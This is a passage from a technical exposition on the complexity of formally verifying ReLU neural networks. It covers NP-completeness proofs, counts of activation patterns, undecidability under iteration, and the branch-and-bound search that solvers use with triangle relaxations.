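A linear program uses only ≤, ≥ and =, but the negation of a non-strict inequality is strict. If the property is y ≤ 1, a violation means y > 1. Replacing this with y ≥ 1 changes the answer for the three-ReLU network, since (1/2, 0) satisfies y ≥ 1 without violating the property. A fixed margin, as in y ≥ 1.001, also fails in general because it misses smaller violations.

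To handle the strict inequality y > 1, the program for each pattern contains the constraint y ≥ 1 + e, where the margin e is a variable that the solver maximises. If the maximum is positive, the corresponding input gives y > 1. If it is zero or negative, no such input exists for that pattern, because any input with y > 1 would allow the positive value e = y − 1. In the three-ReLU network, the maximum is 0 for the six patterns whose cells reach y = 1, and −1 for 000, where y is always 0. The program for 001 is infeasible. No pattern has a positive maximum, so the query y > 1 is UNSAT.

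If an alternative contains several strict inequalities, the same e works for all of them, because the smallest gap is positive at any point that satisfies them all. Adding e ≤ 1 ensures that a maximum exists even when the region is unbounded.

If a property requires an equation, its violations are always strict inequalities. Katz and colleagues illustrate their solver with a network of two ReLUs whose output y always equals its input x. To prove that y = x, a verifier has to rule out both y > x and y < x. If it checked for y ≥ x and y ≤ x instead, it would wrongly report a violation at every input, because both are true when y = x.

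Katz and colleagues leave strict inequalities out of their presentation but note that extended versions of the simplex method handle them directly. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that the language of linear real arithmetic contains both < and ≤, so strictness does not affect which queries are decidable.

### A pattern as a short certificate

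When the answer is SAT, the pattern that led to it is a certificate of n digits, and we can check it by solving one linear program instead of 2ⁿ. If the specification has several alternatives, the certificate also includes which one applies. The query is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time.

The appendix of the 2017 Reluplex paper uses a different certificate, the violating input itself. The checker runs the network on that input and tests whether the output violates the specification. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. Running the network takes time polynomial in the length of the input, but the appendix doesn't show that some violating input is short. For query B, the point (1/√3, 0) is a counterexample, but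 its first coordinate is irrational, so it can't be written in full as a decimal or a fraction of integers. Other counterexamples are rational but have a million digits. Sälzer and Lange doubted only the proof, not the conclusion, and they note that an extended version of the Reluplex paper still contains the gap.

Their repair uses the activation pattern as the certificate. They translate the query into what they call a ReLU-linear program, a list of linear inequalities together with one equation of the form ReLU(…) = z for each ReLU. Its size grows in proportion to the size of the network and the specification. The certificate assigns 0 or 1 to each ReLU equation to mark its phase, and the checker replaces the equation with the linear constraints of that phase. The result is an ordinary linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The certificate needs to supply only the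 phases, because solving the linear program also finds the input.

Fixing the pattern also lets us prove that a short input exists. Suppose that its linear program has N variables and, once we clear the denominators, integer coefficients of at most b binary digits. If the region is bounded and the program has a solution, then its solution set has a corner, where N of the constraints hold as equations and determine the point. Cramer's rule gives each coordinate of the corner as a ratio of two N × N determinants. Each determinant is a sum of N! products of N entries, so it has at most about N·(b + log₂ N) binary digits, which is polynomial in the size of the query. In query B, for example, the solution set for the pattern 111 has the corners (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, −1/2), (5/8, 5/8) and (5/8, −5/8). The original certificate was therefore sound, but only because fixing the phases makes the problem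 linear.

Sälzer and Lange also conclude that the query is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant. A network with 20 ReLUs gives about a million linear programs, no matter how many inputs and purely linear units it has.

An UNSAT answer has no comparable certificate, since one infeasible linear program rules out only one activation pattern. The query is NP-complete, so if every UNSAT answer had a short certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

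### Other activations and other questions

Little in the argument is specific to the ReLU. Wurm shows that guessing the pattern and then solving a linear program is the simplest case of a theorem about linear real arithmetic that Sontag proved in 1985. His two conditions are that the activation function consists of finitely many linear pieces with rational coefficients and that the unknowns enter the computation linearly.

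The first condition also allows the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope instead of 0 for negative s, and step functions, which jump from one constant to another. If each unit has p pieces, there are pⁿ patterns instead of 2ⁿ. A step function needs a strict inequality on one side of each jump, which the variable margin e can encode.

The same method covers properties that compare two inputs. Wurm's examples include monotonicity. In credit scoring, for instance, a risk score should not fall when a risk factor rises. The query contains two copies of the network and links their inputs by linear constraints. For the three-ReLU network, we might ask whether y can fall when x1 rises and x2 stays fixed. Two copies have six ReLUs and 64 combined patterns. The linear program that assigns 111 to both copies already has a solution, because moving from (1/2, 0) to (1, 0) lowers y from 1 to 0.

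Some questions combine "there exists" with "for all". One example is whether an image classifier has a backdoor, a patch of pixels that forces it to choose a particular class whatever the rest of the image contains. If each pixel of the patch has finitely many possible values, a verifier can check each possible patch with an ordinary query, so the question remains decidable. It is probably harder than an ordinary query, however. Wurm proves that no method can always settle it with polynomially many ordinary queries, unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false.

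### Smooth activations

The argument fails if any of its main assumptions is removed, but the effect on decidability depends on which one. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and tanh are not affine on any interval, so no finite set of phases can describe such a unit exactly, and there is no list of linear programs to solve.

This does not prove that verification is undecidable. If each unit squared its pre-activation, the argument would fail in the same way, but the query would become a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which Tarski showed how to decide. The open question mentioned earlier comes from the exponential function in sigmoid and tanh. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) say that the decidability of exact verification for smooth activations rests on contested hypotheses.

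A weaker version of the question allows a tolerance δ > 0. The answer must be "yes" if some input in the region produces an output within distance δ of the violating set, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable. For a large class of activations, including sigmoid, tanh and GELU, this problem is NP-complete even for networks with at most six units in each hidden layer.

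The tolerance allows approximate calculation. The certificate is a rational input, and the checker computes the network's output there with an error of at most δ/4. It accepts if the computed output is within 3δ/2 of the violating set. In a "yes" case the computed distance is at most 5δ/4 for a suitable input, so the checker accepts. In a "no" case it is always more than 7δ/4, so the checker rejects. However, a network whose outputs come close to the violating set without entering it may fail the check.

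### Unbounded iteration

A network that controls a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. Suppose for simplicity that the output becomes the next input. If the number of steps is fixed at T, we can stack T copies of the network into one larger network with T·n ReLUs. The enumeration still works, though the number of patterns grows to 2^(T·n). If the question is whether the system ever reaches a bad state, the number of copies has no limit, so there is no finite list of patterns.

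A verifier could still check one step, then two, then three, and so on. If a bad state is reachable, it will eventually find out. If not, it may go on forever. Bournez and colleagues prove that no cleverer method can solve the problem in general. They consider ReLU networks that map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers and have at most four units in each hidden layer. The question is whether some starting point in one region reaches another region, and the complexity depends on how the query limits the number of steps:

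- If the limit T is in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols to write, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is in binary, so that a short query can allow exponentially many steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, the version of NP that allows exponential instead of polynomial time.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

The proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The network has to store the tape in the digits of a single number. The construction uses base 4 and writes 1 for the bit 0 and 3 for the bit 1, so the tape "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Binary would not work because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 there, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce because it is continuous.

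Numbers that begin with 1 now lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. Two ReLUs can use the gap to read the first bit, for instance by computing ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3). At x = 13/16 this gives 5/4 − 1/4 = 1. To move along the tape, the network multiplies x by 4 and subtracts the digit it has read. In the example, this gives 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the code for the remaining tape "0".

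Siegelmann and Sontag used such an encoding in the 1990s to simulate Turing machines with recurrent networks. Verification adds a difficulty, because its regions are usually boxes, and most points in a box do not encode a tape. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number as a flag, which becomes positive as soon as the simulated machine reads an invalid digit and then stays positive. The target region requires the flag to be 0, so invalid starting points cannot produce a false hit.

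The undecidability result holds even when the region is a single point. The question is then whether one particular machine ever halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for all machines. But if the network runs only once, a one-point region makes the query trivial.

The simulation stretches distances by a factor of 4 each time it moves along the tape. Bournez and colleagues believe networks that never increase distances would be easier to verify over many steps, but they have not proved it.

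### Uncertain weights

So far the weights have been known constants, but in practice they can be uncertain, for example because analog hardware stores them imprecisely or radiation corrupts a memory cell. The question may then be whether any combination of an input and permitted weights leads to a violation.

Fixing the phases no longer makes this question linear. Suppose that the weight −2 on z3 in the three-ReLU network becomes an unknown w between −2.1 and −1.9. For the pattern 111, the output is then y = 2·x1 + w·(2·x1 − 1), which contains the product w·x1. For any fixed input, y is linear in w, so it is largest at w = −2.1 or w = −1.9, and two ordinary queries, one for each value, are enough. This shortcut can fail when a violation consists of several conditions, because the only weight values that satisfy all of them may lie strictly between the two extremes.

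If a network with no ReLUs passes the constant input 1 through two connections that share the weight w, its output is w². If w can take any value between 1.4 and 1.5, the output can equal 2, but only when w = √2. With fixed rational weights, every satisfiable query has a rational solution of polynomial length. Here the only solution is irrational, so the argument for short certificates also fails.

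Wurm proves that the general problem is complete for ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. All these problems are decidable by Tarski's result, but the class contains NP and is probably larger. The theorem holds even for networks without nonlinear activations, but if the weights of such a network are fixed, a single linear program answers the query.

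The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if each weight may vary only within an interval whose width shrinks like 1/Pᶜ, where P is the number of weights and c is any fixed constant. All these results also hold for ReLU networks. For these networks, Wurm also shows that the safety question, whether every permitted choice of weights and inputs gives a safe output, is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ.

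The proof requires some weights to be shared by two connections. Such sharing is realistic, since convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, reuse each weight many times. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is if every connection has its own weight and interval, or if only one weight is uncertain.

If each uncertain weight has only finitely many possible values, as when a fault flips one bit of a stored number, there are finitely many possible networks. The verifier can check each one separately, and each check again reduces to linear programs.

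## How many activation patterns there can be

The enumeration in the decidability proof goes through every string of 0s and 1s, whether or not any input produces it. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ such strings, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Far fewer are feasible, but Huchette and colleagues consider it prohibitive to inspect even the linear pieces that occur, because their number grows so quickly with network size. The growth rate depends on the number of inputs and layers as well as the number of ReLUs.

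### One layer of ReLUs

Each ReLU in the first layer changes phase where its pre-activation is 0. The pre-activation is an affine function of the inputs, so this happens along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. A layer of n ReLUs gives n hyperplanes, which cut the input space into the layer's cells.

Let r(n, d) be the largest number of pieces that n hyperplanes can produce in d dimensions. To find it, we add the hyperplanes one at a time. The first n − 1 cut the new one, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing piece in two, so

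r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1), with r(0, d) = r(n, 0) = 1.

In the plane, for instance, a third line crosses the first two at two points, which divide it into three parts. It therefore adds three pieces to the existing four, making seven.

The binomial coefficients C(n, i), which count the ways to choose i objects out of n, obey a similar rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1). Adding up this rule for i from 0 to d gives the recursion for r, so

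r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ··· + C(n, d).

For almost all weights and biases, a layer has exactly this many cells. It has fewer if, for example, two hyperplanes are parallel or more than d of them meet at a point.

A layer of 50 ReLUs has at most 1,276 cells with two inputs, 2,369,936 with five and about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ with ten. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, strings of 50 binary digits, so with five inputs at most about one in 475 million is feasible. For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of cells grows no faster than n^d, where n is the number of ReLUs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that an algorithm can list the cells in time proportional to n^d.

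The saving disappears once there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, because the sum then includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ. For example, a network that takes images of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If its first layer has 50 ReLUs, that layer can produce all 2⁵⁰ patterns for almost all weights, at least if the pixels can take any real values.

The formula counts only cells with an interior. If a layer has no biases, all its hyperplanes pass through the origin, where every ReLU has input zero and counts as both active and inactive. The origin then belongs to all 2ⁿ cells, so every pattern is technically feasible. As before, a verifier can ignore the cells without an interior.

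### Several layers

The pre-activations of the second layer are affine only within a single cell of the first. Inside such a cell, the n ReLUs of the second layer again give at most n hyperplanes, which cut the cell into at most r(n, d) pieces. Each further layer multiplies the number of cells by at most this factor, so a network with k hidden layers of n ReLUs has at most r(n, d)ᵏ cells with an interior. For fixed k and d, this bound grows no faster than n^(k·d).

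An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, so it can have at most 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸, activation patterns. This bound is smaller than 2³⁰⁰ by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, but it still allows far too many patterns to list.

A second layer can produce more cells than the same ReLUs could in one layer. Three ReLUs in a single layer on two inputs have at most seven cells. Suppose that we keep the first two ReLUs of the running example and replace the third pre-activation with

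s3 = 1 + 2·x1 − 2·z1 − 2·z2.

This equals 1 − |x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|, which is zero along the border of the smaller square with corners (±1/2, ±1/2). The border passes through all four cells of the first two ReLUs, so all eight patterns are feasible.

Froese and colleagues turn the counting argument into an algorithm that works through the layers in order, keeping a list of cells, each with its inequalities and affine map. For each cell, it finds the pieces that the next layer's hyperplanes produce and uses linear programming to discard those whose overlap with the cell is not full-dimensional. On the original three-ReLU network, the first two ReLUs give four cells. The third splits three of them, so the final list has seven cells.

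Once the list is complete, a verifier solves one linear program for each cell and each condition on the output. The total time is at most n^(k·d) times a polynomial in the query size. This is polynomial when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, however wide the layers are.

### A sawtooth with one input

If the depth can vary, a single input is enough to produce exponentially many cells. Consider the function

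h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

on the interval from 0 to 1. It rises from 0 to 1 on the first half and falls back to 0 on the second, so it maps each half onto the whole interval.

Feeding the output of h into another copy of h gives a function with two peaks and four affine pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1, so its output rises and falls once. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the second copy receives the same values in reverse order, and its output rises and falls again. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2ᵏ pieces, with slopes alternating between 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ. No two pieces merge, because neighbouring slopes differ.

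Each copy uses two ReLUs. The first is always active because its input is never negative, and the second can be active or inactive. So k copies have 4ᵏ possible strings for their 2k ReLUs, and exactly 2ᵏ of those strings have cells with an interior. With 20 copies, 40 ReLUs produce 1,048,576 pieces, whereas a single layer of 40 ReLUs on one input can produce at most 41.

A query can be easy even when there are many pieces. Every copy of h maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, so we can tell that the output never exceeds 1 without examining the pieces. To show that verification is hard in general, we need networks that have no such shortcut.

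### Phases as truth values

The standard proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. If a computer can turn every instance into an equivalent verification query in polynomial time, a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT fast.

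The network has one input x for each variable, with 0 standing for false and 1 for true. A linear specification can restrict x to the interval from 0 to 1, but it cannot exclude the numbers in between. For this the network computes

b(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1),

and the query requires b(x) = 0. If the ReLU is inactive, b(x) = x, so x must be 0. If it is active, b(x) = 1 − x, so x must be 1. The phase of this ReLU is therefore the truth value of the variable.

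For each clause, let q1, q2 and q3 be the values of its literals, where a variable contributes x and a negated variable contributes 1 − x. The network computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three literals are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and c = 0. If at least one is true, it outputs 0 and c = 1.

The query is whether some input gives b(x) = 0 for every variable and clause values that add up to m, the number of clauses. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with v variables, the network has only v + m ReLUs, so the translation is fast. Verification is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

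The restriction to 0 and 1 is essential. Take three variables and all eight clauses that contain each of them once, negated or not. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. But if all three inputs are 1/2, the literals of every clause add up to 3/2, so every clause value c is 1 and their sum is 8.

The appendix of the 2017 Reluplex paper, which contains the first version of this proof, tries to exclude such inputs with a different expression,

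ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small positive number. The query requires its value to lie between 0 and ε, which is supposed to force x to be within ε of 0 or 1. At x = 1/2 both ReLUs output 0, so the expression is 0 and the query accepts the input. For the eight-clause formula, the printed construction would thus return SAT although no assignment satisfies the formula.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that the problem is not confined to the midpoint. If ε is at most 1/2, the value lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so the condition excludes nothing. They replace the expression with

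ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals −b(x) and is zero only at 0 and 1. In their first paper on the subject, Sälzer and Lange note that the extended version of the Reluplex paper also repairs this part of the proof, in a slightly different way.

Very simple networks are already hard. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, Sälzer and Lange use

y = Σ |x − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

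where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. With every input between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most v/2 and reaches that value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and it is 0 only if every clause holds. Hence y = v/2 has a solution exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. It also remains NP-hard if every ReLU has only one nonzero incoming weight, as long as the network may contain purely linear units.

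### Few inputs

These reductions use one input for each variable, so they leave open whether verification is easier for networks with few inputs. For a fixed number of layers, enumeration takes polynomial time for any fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. We would prefer an algorithm whose running time is a function of d multiplied by a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, for example, 2^d·n² is about 10⁹, while n^d is 10³⁰.

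Froese and colleagues show that verification is very probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension, even for one hidden layer. They study the problem of deciding whether a network with a single output can produce a positive value for some input. With k hidden layers, this problem is W[k]-hard in the input dimension. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy, and most researchers believe that problems hard for any of them are not fixed-parameter tractable. The problem remains W[k]-hard even if all biases are zero.

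For one hidden layer, the proof starts from a graph in which each vertex has one of k colours. The task is to find one vertex of each colour such that every two are joined by an edge. Nobody knows a method fundamentally better than trying the combinations, whose number grows exponentially with k.

The network has one input per colour, and each vertex corresponds to a whole number that the input of its colour can take. For each vertex w, three ReLUs produce a narrow spike,

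8·ReLU(x − w + 1/8) − 16·ReLU(x − w) + 8·ReLU(x − w − 1/8),

which is 1 at x = w and 0 at a distance of 1/8 or more. A similar spike for each edge reaches 1 when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers at the edge's ends.

This works only if every edge has a different sum. If the vertices had the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would have the same sum as one between 2 and 3. Froese and colleagues therefore take the numbers from a Sidon set, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which all sums of two elements are different.

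The output is the sum of all the spikes. Its maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required vertices, since every colour and every pair of colours then contributes 1. Otherwise at least one contribution is 0, so the maximum is lower by at least 1. After subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 from the output, the network can produce a positive value exactly when the graph contains the required vertices.

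The proof also limits how much any algorithm can improve on enumeration. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, then the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d, as it does for enumeration. Better algorithms may still reduce the constant factor in the exponent, which can make them much faster in practice.

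### One input and narrow layers

Froese and colleagues also prove that with unlimited depth, verification is NP-hard even for a single input. Their network extracts the digits of the input one at a time and uses each digit to select a variable to set to true. With ten variables, for instance, the input 472 selects variables 4, 7 and 2. The remaining layers evaluate a logical formula for that selection. Extracting a digit takes two ReLUs for each possible nonzero value, so the layers become wider as the number of variables grows.

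Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, study networks with one input between 0 and 1, any number of layers and a fixed number of ReLUs per layer. They prove that deciding whether the output can satisfy a linear condition, such as being 0, is NP-complete even with only four ReLUs per layer.

The input stores an assignment with the same base-4 digits as the Turing machine's tape, here 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. But the network also accepts numbers that encode no assignment, and it has to detect them without using many ReLUs. The idea is to apply one small function F again and again:

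- F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, so that the leading digit is 1
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if x is at least 3/4, so that the leading digit is 3
- F(x) = 1 for all other inputs

In the first two cases, F removes a valid leading digit. For example, F(7/16) = 3/4 and F(3/4) = 0. An invalid digit leads to 1, and since F(1) = 1, the value stays there. After v steps, the result is 0 exactly for the 2ᵛ inputs that encode an assignment of v variables.

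This F has jumps at 1/4 and 3/4 that no ReLU network can reproduce. Bournez and colleagues replace the jumps with steep ramps, which let through inputs very close to a valid code. The later layers can magnify small errors exponentially, so the ramps have to be exponentially steep, but their slopes still take only polynomially many digits to write.

The network then reads the assignment digit by digit to check each clause. It moves every digit it has read to the end of the string, so the assignment is intact again for the next clause. One ReLU per layer carries the assignment, another a record of the violated clauses, a third does the arithmetic, and the fourth carries the error that F has detected. If we consider only inputs that encode an assignment, the fourth is unnecessary. The results leave three gaps:

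| ReLUs per layer | Only inputs that encode an assignment | All inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

With one ReLU per layer, the network's function is monotone and has polynomially many pieces. With two per layer, it can have exponentially many, as the sawtooth shows. It is unknown whether verification is hard at this width, so networks with exponentially many pieces may still be easy to verify.

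### Random noise in the weights

All these networks have carefully chosen weights, so the hard queries might disappear if the weights were changed slightly at random. The simplex method can take exponential time in the worst case, but small random changes to the input numbers make its expected time polynomial. This kind of study, in which an adversary chooses the problem and random noise is then added, is called smoothed analysis.

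Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that exact verification remains hard when a network's parameters are randomly perturbed. Every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), and the results are clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to finitely many binary digits. Unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, no verifier can be correct on every network and also have polynomial expected running time for every choice of original network. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs to each ReLU, inputs between 0 and 1, and original weights and biases between −1 and 1.

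An ordinary 3-SAT reduction would not work with this noise, because a single violated clause changes the output by a constant amount, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

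Each clause uses four ReLUs. Three of them together add 1/3 to the output for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true literal after the first, so a satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and a violated one contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum is therefore m/3 for a satisfiable formula with m clauses, and at most 3m/10 for a formula in which no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of the clauses.

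The query uses the midpoint, 19m/60, as its threshold, which leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.0167·m, on each side. By his estimates, the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.0094·m on average. Large deviations from this average become very unlikely as m grows. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

Soltanalian illustrates the role of the margin with a numerical experiment on networks made of identical blocks. If the margin grows with the number of blocks, the noise level at which his guarantee holds half the time is about 0.0011 with either one block or 128. If the margin stays constant, this level falls from 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

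This technical report has a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. Its result deserves more caution than the others until specialists have checked it. However, the main steps are fairly elementary, and the computed maxima for 18 random formulas match the predicted ones up to rounding error.

### Trained networks

None of these theorems is about trained networks. A hardness proof needs only one family of difficult networks, and the families used here encode logical formulas or graphs. Even if P ≠ NP, some verifier could be fast on every network anyone has trained. The theorems also describe how running time grows with size, so they cannot be used to predict how long a particular query about an ACAS Xu network will take.

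Soltanalian says that his theorem does not predict running times for trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms when the network is monotone, when only a few ReLUs are unstable, or when training has produced large margins.

However, we cannot conclude that trained networks are easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the structural requirements of their theorems, such as having one hidden layer and a few different weights. These features therefore do not guarantee an easy query, though this does not show that a typical trained network is hard to verify. Froese and colleagues make a similar point about sparse networks with small weights, since their one-layer construction has both properties.

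Actual counts are more direct, but getting them requires enumeration. Vincent and Schwager listed 93,298 cells for the taxiing network. A single layer on two inputs would need 432 ReLUs to match that count.

The region of the query can reduce the count much further. In a first layer with 50 ReLUs and five inputs, only the hyperplanes that pass through the region matter, because the other ReLUs are stable there. If 12 hyperplanes pass through it, the bound drops from 2,369,936 cells to r(12, 5) = 1,586. For the three-ReLU network, the region with x1 between 3/4 and 1 and x2 between −1/2 and 1/2 lies inside the cell of 111, so a single linear program settles any query on that region with one alternative.

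## How lazy case-splitting avoids enumerating the patterns

Even when a region intersects many cells, a solver rarely needs a separate linear program for every pattern, because it can test many patterns together by leaving some phases unfixed. A lazy solver fixes a phase only when it cannot settle the query otherwise.

### Partial patterns

A partial pattern fixes the phases of some ReLUs and leaves the others open. If we write a question mark for each open ReLU, 1?1 stands for the patterns 101 and 111, and ??? stands for all eight patterns of the three-ReLU network. A partial pattern with k open ReLUs stands for 2ᵏ patterns.

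The linear program for a partial pattern contains the network's equations, the region and the violation. It also contains the exact constraints of each fixed ReLU's phase and a relaxation of each open ReLU, which is a set of linear inequalities that allows every pair (s, z) the ReLU can produce and some it cannot.

If a counterexample's pattern extends the partial pattern, the counterexample's values satisfy all these constraints, so the program has a solution. Therefore, if the program is infeasible, none of the 2ᵏ patterns that extend the partial pattern contains a counterexample, and the solver can discard them all.

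If the program is feasible, its solution may rely on false pairs, so the query is still undecided. The solver then makes a case split on an open ReLU, replacing the problem with two, one for each phase. Once no ReLU is open, the program is exact, as in the enumeration, so the search always ends with the right answer.

In the worst case, the solver refutes nothing until every phase is fixed. The search tree then has 2ⁿ leaves and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 programs, almost twice as many as plain enumeration needs. For three ReLUs, that is 15 programs instead of eight. Lazy splitting saves work only if the solver can refute partial patterns near the top of the tree.

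### The triangle relaxation

The standard relaxation comes from Planet, the solver by Ehlers. Suppose we know that s lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. An open ReLU then satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

In a plot of z against s, these inequalities describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no other linear inequalities in s and z alone can be tighter. Its area is −l·u/2, which shrinks to zero as either bound approaches zero.

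The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible values layer by layer. On the square, s1 and s2 lie between −2 and 2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 2, and s3 = z1 + z2 − 1 lies between −1 and 3. The true maximum of s3 is 1. It cannot reach 3 because z1 equals 2 only at (1, 1) and z2 equals 2 only at (1, −1).

Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. The triangles of the first two ReLUs give z1 ≤ s1/2 + 1 and z2 ≤ s2/2 + 1, so z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 and s3 is at most 2. Ehlers minimises and maximises every node's value in this way. The tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which in turn tighten the bounds, so Planet can repeat the process several times.

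If the bounds satisfy l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is stable and never needs a split. The region used earlier, inside the cell of 111, has x1 between 3/4 and 1 and x2 between −1/2 and 1/2. Interval arithmetic puts s1 and s2 between 1/4 and 3/2 there, so the first two ReLUs are always active. It puts s3 only between −1/2 and 2, so the third ReLU could still be active or inactive. But in a linear program, the constraints z1 = s1 and z2 = s2 imply that s3 = 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 1/2. All three ReLUs are therefore stable.

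### Query A needs no split

Query A asks whether y ≥ 3/2 is possible on the square. With all three ReLUs open, the relaxation includes z3 ≥ 0 and z3 ≥ z1 + z2 − 1. Adding these two inequalities gives 2·z3 ≥ z1 + z2 − 1, so

y = z1 + z2 − 2·z3 ≤ 1.

The program for ??? is infeasible, so solving it rules out all eight patterns at once. The proof does not use the upper side of the triangle.

### The search tree of query C

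Query C is whether y ≤ −1/2 is possible. The relaxation is too loose to settle this query without splitting. The table shows the search when the solver computes bounds once by interval arithmetic, never updates them, and splits on the third ReLU, then the first, then the second.

| Partial pattern | Patterns it covers | Smallest y the relaxation allows | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ??? | 8 | −3/2 | split on ReLU 3 |
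| ??0 | 4 | 0 | none, infeasible |
| ??1 | 4 | −1 | split on ReLU 1 |
| 0?1 | 2 | 0 | none, infeasible |
| 1?1 | 2 | −1 | split on ReLU 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | none, infeasible |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | none, infeasible |

If the third ReLU is inactive, z3 = 0 and y = z1 + z2, which cannot be negative. This rules out four patterns. If it is active, y = 2 − z1 − z2, so a violation requires z1 + z2 ≥ 5/2. The true maximum of z1 + z2 is 2, but at the input (1, 0) the triangles allow z1 = z2 = 3/2, which meets this condition.

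Making the first ReLU inactive sets z1 to 0 and leaves z2 at most 2, which rules out two more patterns. Making it active does not settle the query. At (1, 1), z1 = 2 and s2 = 0, but the second triangle still allows z2 = 1, which gives z1 + z2 = 3. Splitting on the second ReLU limits z1 + z2 to 2 in both cases, so the answer is UNSAT.

The four infeasible leaves cover 4, 2, 1 and 1 patterns. On this small network, the search solved seven linear programs, only one fewer than the eight that enumeration needs.

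The number of programs the solver needs depends on the order of the splits and the margin of the property. If the solver splits on the first ReLU and then the second, it can discard only 00? before it has to split on the third. That tree has 13 programs, more than enumeration needs. With the original order, a query for y ≤ −2 fails at the root, and one for y ≤ −5/4 needs only the split on the third ReLU.

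### Tighter bounds and implied phases

The solver could have avoided the last split by updating the bounds on s2. At 1?1, it minimises s2 subject to all the constraints of the current program, including y ≤ −1/2. The minimum is −1/3, at the input (2/3, 1). With l = −1/3 in place of −2, the triangle becomes

z2 ≤ (6·s2 + 2)/7.

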